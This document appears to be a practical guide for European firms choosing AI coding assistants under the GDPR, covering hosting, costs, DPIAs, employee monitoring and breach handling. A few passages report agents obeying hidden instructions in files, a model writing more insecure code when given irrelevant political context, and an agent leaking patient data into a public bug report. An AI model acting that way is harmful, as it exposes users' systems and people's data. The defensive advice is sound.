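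For each host, the insurer needs the usual data processing agreement, a ban on training models on its data, and a retention period. It should also check who owns the company that runs the model, which may not be the company that owns the data centre. European ownership reduces exposure to foreign orders for data but does not remove it. In 2025 an Ontario court upheld a police order requiring OVHcloud, a French company with a Canadian subsidiary, to produce customer data from servers in France, Britain and Australia. OVHcloud contested the order.

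### Chinese weights on European servers

A model's weights are files of numbers that cannot open an internet connection. A host loads them into a separate program, which turns each prompt into an answer and sends it only to whoever made the request. If Scaleway or the insurer runs Kimi, Moonshot does not receive the prompts, so it has no data to give the Chinese authorities.

The surrounding software can still leak data. Some model packages include scripts that the server runs when it loads the model, and an agent may run commands that contact other machines. The insurer should download the weights in a format that holds only numbers and labels, such as safetensors. It should also read any script that comes with them and block outgoing connections from the model server.

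The remaining risks concern what the model writes. In November 2025 the US security company CrowdStrike reported tests of DeepSeek-R1 that used the downloaded weights, not DeepSeek's service. R1 wrote vulnerable code for 19% of ordinary requests. This rose to about 27% when the request mentioned that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, although the location was irrelevant to the task. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely a side effect of political training than deliberate sabotage.

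An agent can also obey instructions that an attacker has hidden in a file or web page. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that agents using DeepSeek's most secure model at the time were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those using American frontier models. This matters a great deal if the agent reads outside libraries and has a database login. The Center also found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese government narratives more often, which matters little for a premium calculation.

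A US agency has a stake in how the comparison turns out, and both tests used models that DeepSeek has since replaced. The results are a good reason to test the current weights, but poor evidence of how Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 behaves. The insurer could run 50 of its own tasks twice, adding an irrelevant political detail the second time, and compare what a code scanner finds in each set of results.

Tests in 2026 have looked more at whether models refuse harmful requests. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks set by SaferAI, a non-profit, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Mistral found that DeepSeek V4-Pro refused 51% of malicious hacking requests, GLM-5.3 87%, Kimi K3 94% and Mistral's own Large 4 97%. Google's Gemma 4 refused 84%, less than two of the three Chinese models, so country of origin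 is a poor predictor of how often a model will refuse.

This risk falls mainly on the public. The insurer's developers are unlikely to ask for an attack program, and its security team may prefer a model that refuses less. Insecure code and hidden instructions affect the insurer more directly. The insurer can limit both with measures it needs for any model: human review, automatic scanning before release, and running the agent in a container without live data.

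Licences differ even between models from one developer. Mistral released Large 4 under its own "Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight" licence and Medium 3.5 under a modified version of the standard, permissive MIT licence. Such modifications can matter, as Devstral 2's modified MIT licence excluded companies with group revenue above $20 million a month, and most insurers earn more than that. According to Mistral's price page, commercial users who host its models need a separate licence. The insurer should have a lawyer read the exact licence for each model, Chinese or European, and keep a copy with the downloaded weights.

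Public clients may also forbid Chinese models. Whether a ban covers downloaded weights depends on its wording. The Czech cybersecurity agency's July 2025 warning about DeepSeek, for example, exempted open models that run locally with no connection to the company's servers. A contract that bans "Chinese AI" has no such exception, and the insurer could breach it without sending any data to China. Large 4 is the safer choice for such a client.

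### How far behind are the open models?

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a few months, and the gap depends on the task. In May, the research group Epoch AI reported that the lag on its general index had averaged four months since January.

The lag may be longer in cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models from four to seven months earlier. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Open models can still do difficult work in this field. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October report in which GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six Firefox releases, using security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

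Large 4 is close to the best Chinese models on coding. The table uses results that Mistral published with the model's weights. FrontierCode tests whether the person in charge of a project would accept the agent's change, and Terminal-Bench tests how well the agent works on the command line. The last column shows results from professional graders, who compared two answers without knowing which model wrote them.

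| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Share of prompts where graders preferred Large 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 19.7% | 41% | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 31% | 56% |
| GLM-5.3 | 17.8% | 40% | 64% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.3% | 21% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | – | 22% |

Mistral chose these comparisons, and the charts for the two benchmarks include no closed models. The leads of 0.4 and 1 percentage point are also too small to show which of the top two models is better on either benchmark. Large 4's result on the Coding Agent Index, from the benchmark company Artificial Analysis, is more useful to a buyer. The model matched GLM-5.3 at 48% while using 47% fewer tokens per task, which makes each task cheaper and usually faster.

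The graders preferred Opus 5.5 to Large 4 in 78% of comparisons, which shows a real gap with the best closed models. Both answers may work even when graders prefer one for being tidier, so 78% is not Large 4's failure rate. In an earlier blind test that Mistral ran with the data company Surge AI, graders gave the preview of Large 4 an average of 3.74 out of 5 and Claude Opus 5 4.22. A developer might hardly notice the difference in line completion and routine fixes. Long tasks give the weaker model more chances to make mistakes, so the insurer should include several long tasks in any trial.

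### Memory and hardware

To run a model at a useful speed, a server has to hold all the model's parameters in the memory of its graphics processors. The memory needed is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used for each one. At 4 bits (half a byte) per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters needs 500 GB.

| Model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | Weights at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
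| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 128 billion | 64 GB | 128 GB |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 500 GB | 1,000 GB |
| Qwen 3.8 | 2.4 trillion | 1,200 GB | 2,400 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 2,800 GB |

The parameter counts for the two Chinese models come from Tunguz, a technology investor. Storing each parameter in fewer bits saves memory but can make answers slightly worse, so the insurer should test the compressed version it will run.

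A common server has eight Nvidia H200 processors with 141 GB of memory each, 1,128 GB in total. Large 4 fits at 4 bits and leaves 628 GB free. The server needs much of that to hold the history of every open session, which can be very long for an agent. At 8 bits only 128 GB would be left, which could be too little for a busy team. Kimi K3 does not fit even at 4 bits, so it needs newer processors or a second server.

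Speed depends more on how many parameters the model uses for each token. Large 4 uses 49 billion. Medium 3.5 uses all 128 billion, so it does about 2.6 times as much calculation per token, even though it needs far less memory.

### When does self-hosting pay?

The break-even team size is the fixed monthly cost of self-hosting divided by the monthly price per developer of the hosted service the insurer would otherwise buy.

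Take the same monthly work as before: 192 million cached input tokens, 8 million new input tokens and 2 million output tokens per developer. With Claude Opus 5 in an EU region, this costs $215.60. On Mistral's list prices, Large 4 costs:

- Cached input: 192 × $0.07 = $13.44
- New input: 8 × $0.70 = $5.60
- Output: 2 × $2.10 = $4.20

That makes $23.24, or $25.56 with the 10% surcharge for the European address. Serving all 40 developers would cost about $1,020 a month, compared with $8,624 for Opus 5.

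Server costs vary too much between suppliers for one figure to fit everyone. Suppose the insurer can either rent an eight-processor server for $4 per processor per hour (8 × $4 × 730 hours = $23,360 a month) or buy one for $400,000 and use it for four years. The server draws 10 kilowatts, and electricity costs $0.20 per kilowatt-hour. Either way, the insurer also pays $5,000 for part of an engineer's time.

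| | Rented server | Bought server |
|---|---|---|
| Server | $23,360 | $8,333 |
| Electricity | Included | $1,460 |
| Engineer's time | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| **Monthly total** | **$28,360** | **$14,793** |
| Break-even against Opus 5 in an EU region | 132 developers | 69 developers |
| Break-even against Large 4 from Mistral in Europe | 1,110 developers | 579 developers |

On these assumptions, removing the outside processor by self-hosting would cost the insurer more than buying the same model from Mistral. With 40 developers, the extra cost would be about $27,300 a month, or $683 per developer, for a rented server, and about $344 per developer for a bought one.

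The figures in the last row are optimistic because they are based on one server handling all the developers. With 132 developers, the average load over a 160-hour working month would be about 460 output tokens a second, with higher peaks. A good server can probably handle that, but it is much less likely to handle 1,110 developers. Each additional server raises the cost, and a company that cannot work without its assistant would also need a spare server.

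Heavier use lowers the break-even number of developers, as long as the same server can handle the load. Spheron's *Mistral API Pricing vs Self-Hosted LLMs* puts the break-even point with GPT-6 and Claude Opus 4.8 at 16 million to 108 million tokens a day, which in this example would be only about 3 to 16 developers. Spheron sells access to graphics processors, so it has a commercial interest in self-hosting. A threshold in tokens also suits coding agents badly, since most of their input comes from the cache at a tenth of the normal price.

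The comparison with Opus 5 also leaves out quality. Moving from Opus 5 to Mistral's European service would save about $190 per developer each month. If a developer costs $60 an hour, slightly more than three extra hours of corrections a month would cancel that saving. The insurer can run a trial that records how long developers spend on similar tasks with each model.

A small private server may make more sense than one for the whole company. Medium 3.5 at 4 bits fits on a single H200 with 77 GB to spare, and renting one at the same rate costs $2,920 a month before staff time. If the licence allows it, the insurer could reserve this server for the five or so developers who have to work with claims data, while the others use a hosted assistant with synthetic data. If the insurer bought the processor and kept it in its own building, no outside company would be involved in that part of the work.

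## Assessing and approving a tool

After comparing the tools, the insurer in Lyon has to have someone decide which one its developers may use and sign the decision. Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before the processing starts if it is likely to put people at high risk. For lower-risk uses, a page of written reasons is usually enough.

### When a coding assistant needs a DPIA

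Article 35(3) lists three kinds of processing that always need a DPIA:

- extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects
- large-scale processing of sensitive data, such as health records, or of criminal records
- systematic large-scale monitoring of public areas

An agent that can read a hospital's records could fall under the second, but most coding assistants fit none of them.

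For other processing, regulators apply nine criteria, which the EDPB endorsed in 2018. They are evaluation or scoring, automated decisions with serious effects, systematic monitoring, sensitive data, large scale, combined datasets, vulnerable people, new technology, and processing that stops people from exercising a right or using a service. Processing that meets two criteria usually requires a DPIA, and meeting one can be enough, according to the law-firm overview *National DPIA blacklists* (2020).

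The result depends on what the tool can read and what the employer does with its statistics.

| Use | Criteria that apply | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Completion in a repository with synthetic data | New technology, arguably | Short record |
| Agent that can open claims files with medical notes | Sensitive data, large scale, new technology | DPIA |
| Dashboard that ranks developers by accepted suggestions | Evaluation, systematic monitoring, vulnerable people | DPIA |

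Employees count as vulnerable because they can't easily refuse their employer. The insurer could therefore need a DPIA for the dashboard even if the assistant never receives customer data.

Each national authority also publishes a list of processing that always needs a DPIA. The French list includes constant monitoring of employees' activity. The German authorities' joint list includes large-scale processing of data on employees' behaviour that the employer could use to evaluate their work in ways that have consequences for them. The insurer should check the current list in each country where it has developers.

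The same authorities' guidance on AI is more practical. In 2024 the CNIL advised organisations to start from a specific need and to list permitted and prohibited uses of generative AI. The German authorities advised employers in May 2024 to provide work accounts, so that staff don't use private ones, and to involve the works council.

If the insurer decides against a DPIA, it should record why, along with its data protection officer's view. A one-page record can cover the tool and plan, the contract date, the permitted repositories, the settings, the transfer basis and the criteria the insurer considered. When it's unclear whether a DPIA is necessary, the insurer should do one. A single DPIA can cover several similar tools, which saves work if two teams want different assistants for the same repositories.

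### What goes into the assessment

The EDPB adopted a common DPIA template on 10 March 2026 for public consultation until 9 June, and encouraged organisations to use the draft in the meantime. The pending Digital Omnibus would go further by having the Commission adopt a common template and method, according to Matheson's *EDPB adopts common DPIA template*.

Under the EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’) Explainer* (2026), organisations can keep their own method for rating risks and use the template to record the results. For a coding assistant, its parts would cover the following, in this order:

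1. **Overview.** The controller, every processor and sub-processor, the launch date, the reason for the DPIA and what it leaves out.
2. **Description.** The data from the inventory, the purpose, and the route of a prompt from the editor to the model, including storage, transfers and deletion.
3. **Legal analysis.** The lawful basis, any exception for health data, retention periods, and the measures for security, individuals' rights and transfers.
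4. **Necessity and proportionality.** The effect on people when the tool works as intended, and whether less data would do.
5. **Risks and action plan.** What could go wrong, how serious it would be, the extra measures, who is responsible for each and what risk remains.
6. **Consultation.** The data protection officer's advice and the views of the people concerned, here mainly the developers.
7. **Decision.** Approval, approval with conditions or refusal, signed by a responsible manager.

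It's easy to concentrate on hackers in part 5 and write almost nothing in part 4. If a provider keeps prompts for 30 days, as agreed, any customer's medical details in them stay on another company's servers for that time. This belongs in part 4 because it happens even when nothing goes wrong. Part 5 would cover an agent pasting those details into a public bug report.

For part 5, eu-LISA usefully divides security risks into insecure code the model writes, sensitive material it receives, and new ways to attack an agent. It also warns that logs kept for debugging may contain code and prompts, and that a provider may later train on them.

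The EDPB also asks whether each safeguard is planned, partly implemented or implemented. A safeguard counts as implemented only if there is evidence that it works, so an untested ignore file doesn't qualify. Before signing, the insurer can compare the finished document with the shorter checklist in *Criteria for an acceptable DPIA* by WP29, the EDPB's predecessor.

If the risk is still high after all the measures, Article 36 requires the insurer to consult the regulator before starting. The regulator has up to eight weeks to give written advice and can take six more for a complex case. Removing the agent's access to claims files would usually be quicker than consulting the regulator.

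### Developers are data subjects too

Business subscriptions often show administrators when each developer last used the assistant, how many suggestions they accepted and what their use cost. The insurer can easily justify using these figures to check whether it needs all 40 licences. Ranking developers by them is much harder to justify, partly because they measure work badly. For example, a developer who spends a day understanding a fault and then deletes ten lines of code would appear to have done little.

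The CNIL fined a property company €40,000 in December 2024 over a similar problem. The company's software counted employees as inactive if it detected no typing or mouse movement for a set period of 3 to 15 minutes, and also took regular screenshots. The CNIL pointed out that people may be working during such periods, for example in meetings or on the phone. The company had also failed to inform its staff properly and not carried out a DPIA.

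Before turning the tool on, the insurer should tell developers what the tool records, why, who can see it and for how long. Consent is a poor legal basis here because employees may not feel free to refuse. If the insurer collects usage statistics to manage licences, it can't simply start using them in appraisals.

In Germany, section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act also gives the works council a right of co-determination over technical systems "intended" to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court applies this to any system suitable for monitoring, whatever the employer intends. A dashboard with figures for each developer is therefore likely to need the council's agreement, even if no manager plans to open it. If the employer and the council can't agree, a conciliation board decides.

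In January 2024, the Hamburg Labour Court refused a works council's request for an urgent order to stop a medical technology company from letting employees use ChatGPT (24 BVGa 1/24). Employees used it in a browser through their own accounts, and the court refused the order because the company couldn't see when or how they used those accounts.

The ruling gives employers an incentive to have staff use private accounts, since this may avoid co-determination. But private accounts leave the employer with no data processing agreement, which is the more serious problem. The court could well have decided differently if the employer had used a business plan with an administrator's dashboard.

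French companies with at least 50 employees must consult their works council before introducing new technology. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre suspended a company's new AI tools because the consultation was unfinished, even though the company called the project a pilot. The insurer should therefore consult before developers start a trial.

An agreement with the works council can settle most of this. It could let only the person who manages licences see individual figures, give managers totals only for groups of at least five, delete the figures after 90 days and exclude them from appraisals. The law may give employees less protection in the longer term. *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (Turki, 2026) reports on a study for the European Trade Union Institute, which concludes that the Digital Omnibus would weaken employees' data protection rights.

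### Four options for a health software firm

Suppose a 40-person firm in Leipzig makes appointment software for clinics, and its developers want an agent to help fix faults. Some faults show up only in support logs, which contain patients' names, appointment times and hospital departments. An appointment in oncology reveals something about a patient's health, so the logs contain sensitive data under Article 9.

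The clinics are the controllers of the patient data, and the firm is their processor. The coding assistant's provider would be a sub-processor, so the firm needs the clinics' authorisation before it sends the provider a log containing patient data, however good the contract is. The clinics are also responsible for any DPIA on patient data, with the firm's help. The firm is the controller of its developers' usage data.

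| Option | Data sent | Contract | Transfer basis | Remaining risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US tool, consumer plan | Code, anything the agent opens, private account data | Consumer terms, no data processing agreement | Possibly the Data Privacy Framework, but this doesn't replace the missing agreement | Training on prompts; no control over accounts | Refuse |
| Same tool, business plan with EU region | Code, synthetic patients, work account data | Data processing agreement with no training | None needed for processing that stays in the EU; framework or standard clauses for the rest | US orders to the parent company; features outside the region | Approve without patient data |
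| Chinese-run API | Code, anything the agent opens, account data | Standard terms that don't meet Article 28 | No adequacy decision; standard clauses and an assessment the firm could hardly complete | Access by Chinese authorities; training | Refuse for the clinics' software |
| Open-weight model on a European host | Code and selected log extracts | Data processing agreement with the host | None if support and sub-processors stay in the EEA | Weaker model; mistakes in the firm's own setup | Approve for log faults, once the clinics agree |

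The first two rows concern the same software, but the plan makes a large difference. For example, Cursor could train its models on users' code, prompts and actions in the editor if Privacy Mode was off, according to its *Data Use & Privacy Overview* of June 2026. Defra's *Cursor*, guidance for the ministry's developers, states that the setting was on by default for business accounts, while free and Pro users had to choose for themselves. An administrator could also stop team members from turning it off (Cursor's *Privacy and data*).

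The firm should therefore buy the business plan for everyone and reserve the European host for the two or three developers who have to read logs. Those developers should still remove names and other details they don't need.

If the developers can reproduce every fault with invented patient data, the firm doesn't need the European host, and the business plan would be enough. A short record would probably do instead of a DPIA, as long as the firm makes little use of developer statistics.

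Suppose instead that the European host has no C5 attestation, which is an audit report based on criteria from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. Section 393 of Book V of the German Social Code generally requires this attestation when healthcare providers, statutory health insurers or their processors use cloud services for health data. The small European host would then be unsuitable for the logs, while a US provider with an attested service in Frankfurt might qualify. If the clinics still refused to authorise the US provider because of its American parent, the developers would have to work on those faults without an assistant.

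The answer could also change if the host's support engineers in India can open the firm's prompts, because the firm would then have a transfer to assess and the host would lose much of its advantage. The Chinese-run API could become acceptable for a separate open-source library with no personal data.

### Rules for daily use

An approval that just says "Copilot: yes" leaves each developer to guess the limits. The Leipzig firm should write down at least these:

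- **Repositories.** The assistant may read only listed repositories. A new one stays off the list until someone has checked it for patient data.
- **Agent permissions.** The agent gets its own login to a test database, which expires after the task. It can't post to public websites, and a person approves any message that leaves the firm.
- **Logs.** The firm keeps session transcripts for a fixed period, such as 60 days, and only two named people can open them.
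- **Requests from individuals.** One person knows where prompts, transcripts and indexes are stored and how to ask each provider to search or delete them.

The retention period for transcripts is a compromise. If the firm deletes them after a week, it may be unable to work out what an agent sent last month. If it keeps them for years, it builds another store of patient data and a detailed record of how each developer works.

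The clinic has one month to answer a patient's request, including any time the firm and the provider take. In its listing in Slack's app directory, which predates the SpaceX takeover, Cursor promised to process deletion requests within 30 days. If the firm took a week to forward a request and Cursor then took the full 30 days, the clinic's answer would be late. Developers can make requests too, and the answer would include their own prompts and usage figures.

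### When an agent exposes personal data

At 16:00 on a Friday, a developer in Leipzig notices that the agent has copied part of a clinic's log into a public bug report. The report shows 60 patients' names and the departments they visited.

1. The developer stops the agent, takes the report offline and saves the transcript, which shows what the agent copied and when.
2. The firm cancels any password or key that was in the extract.
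3. The firm phones the clinic at 17:00, before it has the full picture. As a processor, it must notify the clinic without undue delay.
4. The clinic notifies its regulator by 17:00 on Monday. It has 72 hours from becoming aware of the breach, and the weekend counts. It can send missing details later.
5. The clinic tells the patients if the breach is likely to put them at high risk. With named patients and departments such as oncology on a public page, it probably has to.

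Under the EDPB's guidelines on breach notification, the clinic becomes aware of the breach when the firm informs it. If the exposed data were the firm's own, such as its employees' records, the 72 hours would start once the firm was reasonably certain that a breach had happened. Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) reports that the proposed extension to 96 hours had not changed the 72-hour limit by early November.

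Sending unnecessary data in a prompt is not always a breach. If the agent sent the log only to an approved sub-processor, under a contract that covered such data, the firm may have sent too much without disclosing it to anyone unauthorised. If a developer sent the log through a private account, the clinic should treat it as a breach. The clinic must record every breach, but it doesn't have to notify the regulator of one that is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

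The software itself can also upload more data than a task needs. In July 2026 a researcher found that Grok Build, then a separate command-line tool from Elon Musk's AI company, uploaded whole repositories to the company's cloud storage. In one test it sent 5.1 gigabytes for a task that needed 192 kilobytes, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). The uploads included the code's history and .env files, which often hold passwords, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud*. One user who had started the tool in their home directory saw it upload their documents, photos and password database (Willison, 2026, *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*).

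SpaceXAI said it had kept data by default for users without zero data retention. It turned off this default on 12 July and promised to delete everything it had collected. CyberInsider's *SpaceXAI admits Grok retained developer data in open source announcement* notes that the company stopped the uploads with a setting on its own servers, which it could in theory reverse. Customers had no clear way to verify the deletion.

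A firm that had used the tool would have had to assume that everything in the affected folders had been uploaded. It should have replaced its passwords and keys immediately, then used its data inventory to identify whose records were in those folders. Permission prompts would not have helped, because the upload was separate from the agent's visible work. Limiting outgoing connections and running the tool in a container with only one repository would have helped a lot.

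### Private accounts

Approving a tool has little effect if developers use a different one. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Almost half of the employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's rules, including by uploading sensitive company information to public tools. In the 2024 *Work Trend Index* from Microsoft and LinkedIn, 78% of people who used AI at work brought their own tools, as did 80% in small and medium-sized companies.

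Employers report much less use. In a 2025 survey by Bitkom, the German digital industry association, only 8% of companies thought their staff widely used private AI tools. The questions differ, and Microsoft sells a competing product, but the gap suggests that many employers don't know what their staff use. None of these surveys was specifically about developers, who can install tools more easily than most employees.

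The Leipzig firm can block consumer logins and the web addresses of unapproved tools. Inspecting each developer's traffic to find private accounts would count as monitoring and carry the same duties towards staff and the works council. The firm will probably achieve more by approving a good tool quickly, because a developer who has waited three months for an answer, or has only a weak model, has an obvious reason to use a private account.

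Regulators have so far shown more interest in the providers. No well-known GDPR fine, including the large penalties against OpenAI, Meta, TikTok and Uber, concerns an employer's use of a coding assistant. But the Dutch data protection authority warned in August 2024 that it had received several breach notifications after employees put personal data into chatbots. In one case, someone at a doctor's practice had entered patients' medical data. The authority treated such use as a data breach when it broke the employer's rules, and noted that it was often unlawful even when the employer allowed it.

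The lack of fines should not reassure an employer much. The maximum fine for failing to carry out a required DPIA, sign a data processing agreement or report a breach is €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum rises to €20 million or 4% for unlawful transfers and breaches of the basic principles. For a small firm, the French property company's €40,000 fine is a more realistic guide than these limits.

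### How Cursor changed after approval

A firm that approved Cursor in June 2026 would have had reason to reopen its decision at least six times by early December.

| Date | What changed | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| 15 July | Cursor's data terms added SpaceXAI to the providers whose policies users should read | Sub-processors and their retention periods |
| 14 August | SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor | Whether the ban on training covers the new parent and its affiliates |
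| 17 August | Cursor launched Origin, a code-hosting service, on by default for paid plans | Whether to turn it off; its storage and deletion terms |
| Late August | OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models, with a cutoff of 12 November | Replacement models and their suppliers |
| 30 November | SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build | The new agent features and their permissions |
| 2 December | OpenAI agreed to keep supplying models | The supplier list and the new conditions |

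ConductAtlas recorded the change of terms in July. According to Cursor, the process that led to the purchase began in April, when Cursor and SpaceXAI announced a partnership to train models. An attentive customer could have started asking questions then.

The ownership change did not cancel existing data processing agreements, but it made their wording more important. In June, Cursor promised that with Privacy Mode on, neither it nor its model providers would train on customers' data. After August, customers needed to know whether that promise also bound the new parent company, which trains its own models. In October, The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reported an internal investigation. The investigation doesn't prove that any data reached SpaceX, but it would justify asking for a written answer.

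New products on an existing account need the same attention. *Cursor Origin is on by default, and its data terms are missing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cursor had published no data terms for Origin when it switched the service on. Customers still had to connect an organisation and choose repositories before their GitHub code appeared there, so the default alone did not move that code. Grok Bot, a personal agent that also works with Cursor accounts, needs to store data, so the older privacy setting that forbids storage blocks it completely. A reply in the forum thread *Privacy and Term of Use of Grok Bot with Cursor account* says that with Privacy Mode on, no model provider, including xAI, trains on Grok Bot data, but that reply is not a contractual commitment.

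*OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended its November deadline when it arrived, and that the December agreement then kept its models in the product. A firm that had rushed to a new supplier in September might have done an unnecessary assessment, while one with no second approved model would have spent three months not knowing whether its developers could keep working as before.

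*SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (Smith, 2026) reports that Cursor's new name came with a rebuilt agent and more work in parallel. The name is also likely to cause mistakes, because older articles about Grok Build describe the command-line tool from the July incident. The approval should therefore name the legal entity and the exact product as well as the brand. For example, SpaceXAI's *Terms of Service* (2026) for consumer services name SpaceXAI LLC of Nevada as the contracting party, and separate terms apply to businesses.

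### When to review an approval

The firm should set a review date, perhaps every six months, and reopen the approval earlier if any of these things happens:

- the provider gets a new owner, or the contract moves to another company
- a sub-processor, model or processing location changes
- the provider changes its terms on training or retention, or turns on a new feature by default
- the agent gains access to a new kind of data or system
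- a court or regulator removes the basis for a transfer
- the firm has a data breach, or finds developers using an unapproved tool

One named person should receive the provider's notices and be able to turn the tool off. That person doesn't have to stop all work whenever a notice arrives. If a provider adds a sub-processor, developers can usually continue in repositories with synthetic data while the firm checks the new company. An agent that reads patient logs should lose that access until the check is complete and, where the authorisation requires it, the clinics have had a chance to object.

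## How data protection law shapes the European market

After all these checks, the insurer in Lyon has fewer assistants to choose from than a similar company in Boston would. Data protection law explains part of the difference, but so do model quality, computing capacity, price and US foreign policy. A restriction blamed on the GDPR may therefore have another cause.

| Restriction | What causes it | Who could lift it |
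|---|---|---|
| No customer records in DeepSeek's standard API | The GDPR, because the terms don't meet Article 28 | DeepSeek, with a proper agreement and a valid basis for transfers |
| No claims files in a certified US provider's assistant | The insurer's own caution | The insurer |
| No European region for Claude bought directly from Anthropic | The supplier's decision | Anthropic |
| A weaker model if the insurer insists on a European developer | Model quality | Mistral or a new competitor |
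| No Kimi K3 on a single server with eight H200 processors | Hardware and price | The insurer, with a larger budget |
| No Claude Fable 5 in the second half of June 2026 | US export controls | The US government |

Only the DeepSeek and Fable restrictions are legal bars, and only the DeepSeek one comes from data protection law. A restriction is a legal bar if the law would stop the insurer even if the supplier and the insurer's managers all agreed to go ahead.

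The categories influence each other. A clinic may refuse a lawful US provider because it expects the Court of Justice to annul the Data Privacy Framework. A supplier may hold a product back because it fears a fine or because it has too few processors in Europe, and the product's absence looks the same to the customer either way.

### Which models reached Europe late

In June 2026 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, published *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK.

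That is about 41 releases in the EU and 26 in the UK, so GovAI's total of 68 cases seems to count a release twice if it was late in both places. GovAI judged regulation to be the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases. It judged data protection to be the main regulatory barrier, especially the rules on training models with personal data. In nine cases the main cause was something else, such as a shortage of computing capacity or missing language support.

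The AI Act does not appear to have caused delays, as Figueiredo (2026) also reported in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*. But the Act's duties for general-purpose models only began in August 2025, and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, after the study period.

The results are fairly reassuring for a team that writes code. Text models seemed to face lower barriers than image, audio and live video models. In 2024, the EU waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, then the highest-ranked model on Epoch AI's capability index. But Anthropic opened the API to European and American developers on the same day, so European developers could use the model in a coding tool during the wait.

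Meta had the highest rate, with about 26% of its releases delayed or withheld in the EU, but few of the assistants that the insurer is considering depend on Meta's models. Delays have also become rarer. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a public release in the EU or the UK. The 11% is an average over eight years, so it is of little use for predicting what a buyer should expect now.

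A model can be available in Europe but unsuitable for some uses. Release dates don't show restrictions such as the global routing of Claude Fable 5.1 on Amazon Bedrock.

### Why the cause of a delay is uncertain

GovAI relied on public sources and describes its attributions as tentative. A company that blames European rules for a delay may be right, but it may also want those rules changed. If it gives no reason, researchers have to infer one from circumstances, such as an open investigation by a regulator. A company may also have several reasons, but GovAI named only the main one.

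The general finding probably holds despite these problems. If a third of the 56 attributions to regulation were wrong, regulation would still be the main cause in about 37 of the 68 cases. The exact share and the length of the delay that regulation caused in each case are much less certain.

The UK kept most of the GDPR after leaving the EU but had fewer delays. GovAI attributes this to the EU's more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on how the rules apply to language models. If that is right, European regulators could shorten delays by issuing guidance sooner, without reducing anyone's rights. The Digital Omnibus would go further and change the rules.

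Some coverage went beyond what the study measured. Markeviciute, in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, wrote that the rules were "stalling AI adoption". GovAI recorded when companies released models, not how many people or businesses used them. An employer can adopt AI quickly using a model released three months earlier.

### A survey with a much higher figure

A 2025 survey by the trade group ACT | The App Association reported that six in ten small technology firms in the EU and UK had faced delayed access to the most advanced AI models. The polling company TechnoMetrica questioned more than 1,000 firms across the EU, the UK and the United States.

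ACT campaigns against what it calls a "regulate first, innovate later" approach, so it has an interest in a high figure. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple supplied more than half of ACT's funding. The member that ACT quotes on delayed access complains about Apple Intelligence and iPhone Mirroring, neither of which is a coding model. Apple had held both back in the EU, citing the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition rules for large platforms, rather than the GDPR.

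The survey and GovAI's study can both be right, because the survey counts firms and the study counts releases. If each release independently has an 11% chance of being delayed, a firm that follows eight releases has a 1 − 0.89⁸ = 61% chance of encountering at least one delay. One late model can also affect thousands of firms. Survey respondents may also have included delays from other causes, such as an employer's slow approval process.

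The effect of European rules looks smaller when European firms are compared with American ones. In *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* (Jones, 2025), nearly 60% of the European firms reported that regulation had delayed their products, but so did 44% of the American firms. About 60% of the European developers had not removed or downgraded any features to comply.

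ACT's estimate of the cost is far less reliable than its survey answers. It puts the average loss at $109,000 to $375,000 per firm each year. Most of the upper figure is savings that firms supposedly miss while they wait for a model. ACT calculates these as follows:

- It starts with a typical firm's yearly operating costs, $1.75 million.
- It multiplies them by the share of firms that save money with AI (0.85) and the share that face delays (0.60).
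- It assumes that half the savings depend on the delayed models (0.50) and that firms can't make up 70% of the loss in other ways (0.70).

ACT calculates that a one-year delay costs a firm about $312,000 in missed savings, or 18% of operating costs, but the calculation leaves out how much firms save. ACT's own survey puts the median saving at 8.9% of costs, so a typical firm could not lose 18% by waiting. Multiplying by 0.089 reduces the missed savings to about $28,000 for a one-year delay and $7,000 for three months. Adding back ACT's estimate of lost revenue brings the total to roughly $38,000 to $90,000. That could still hurt a small firm, but it is between a quarter and a third of what ACT claims.

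### Nineteen days without Fable

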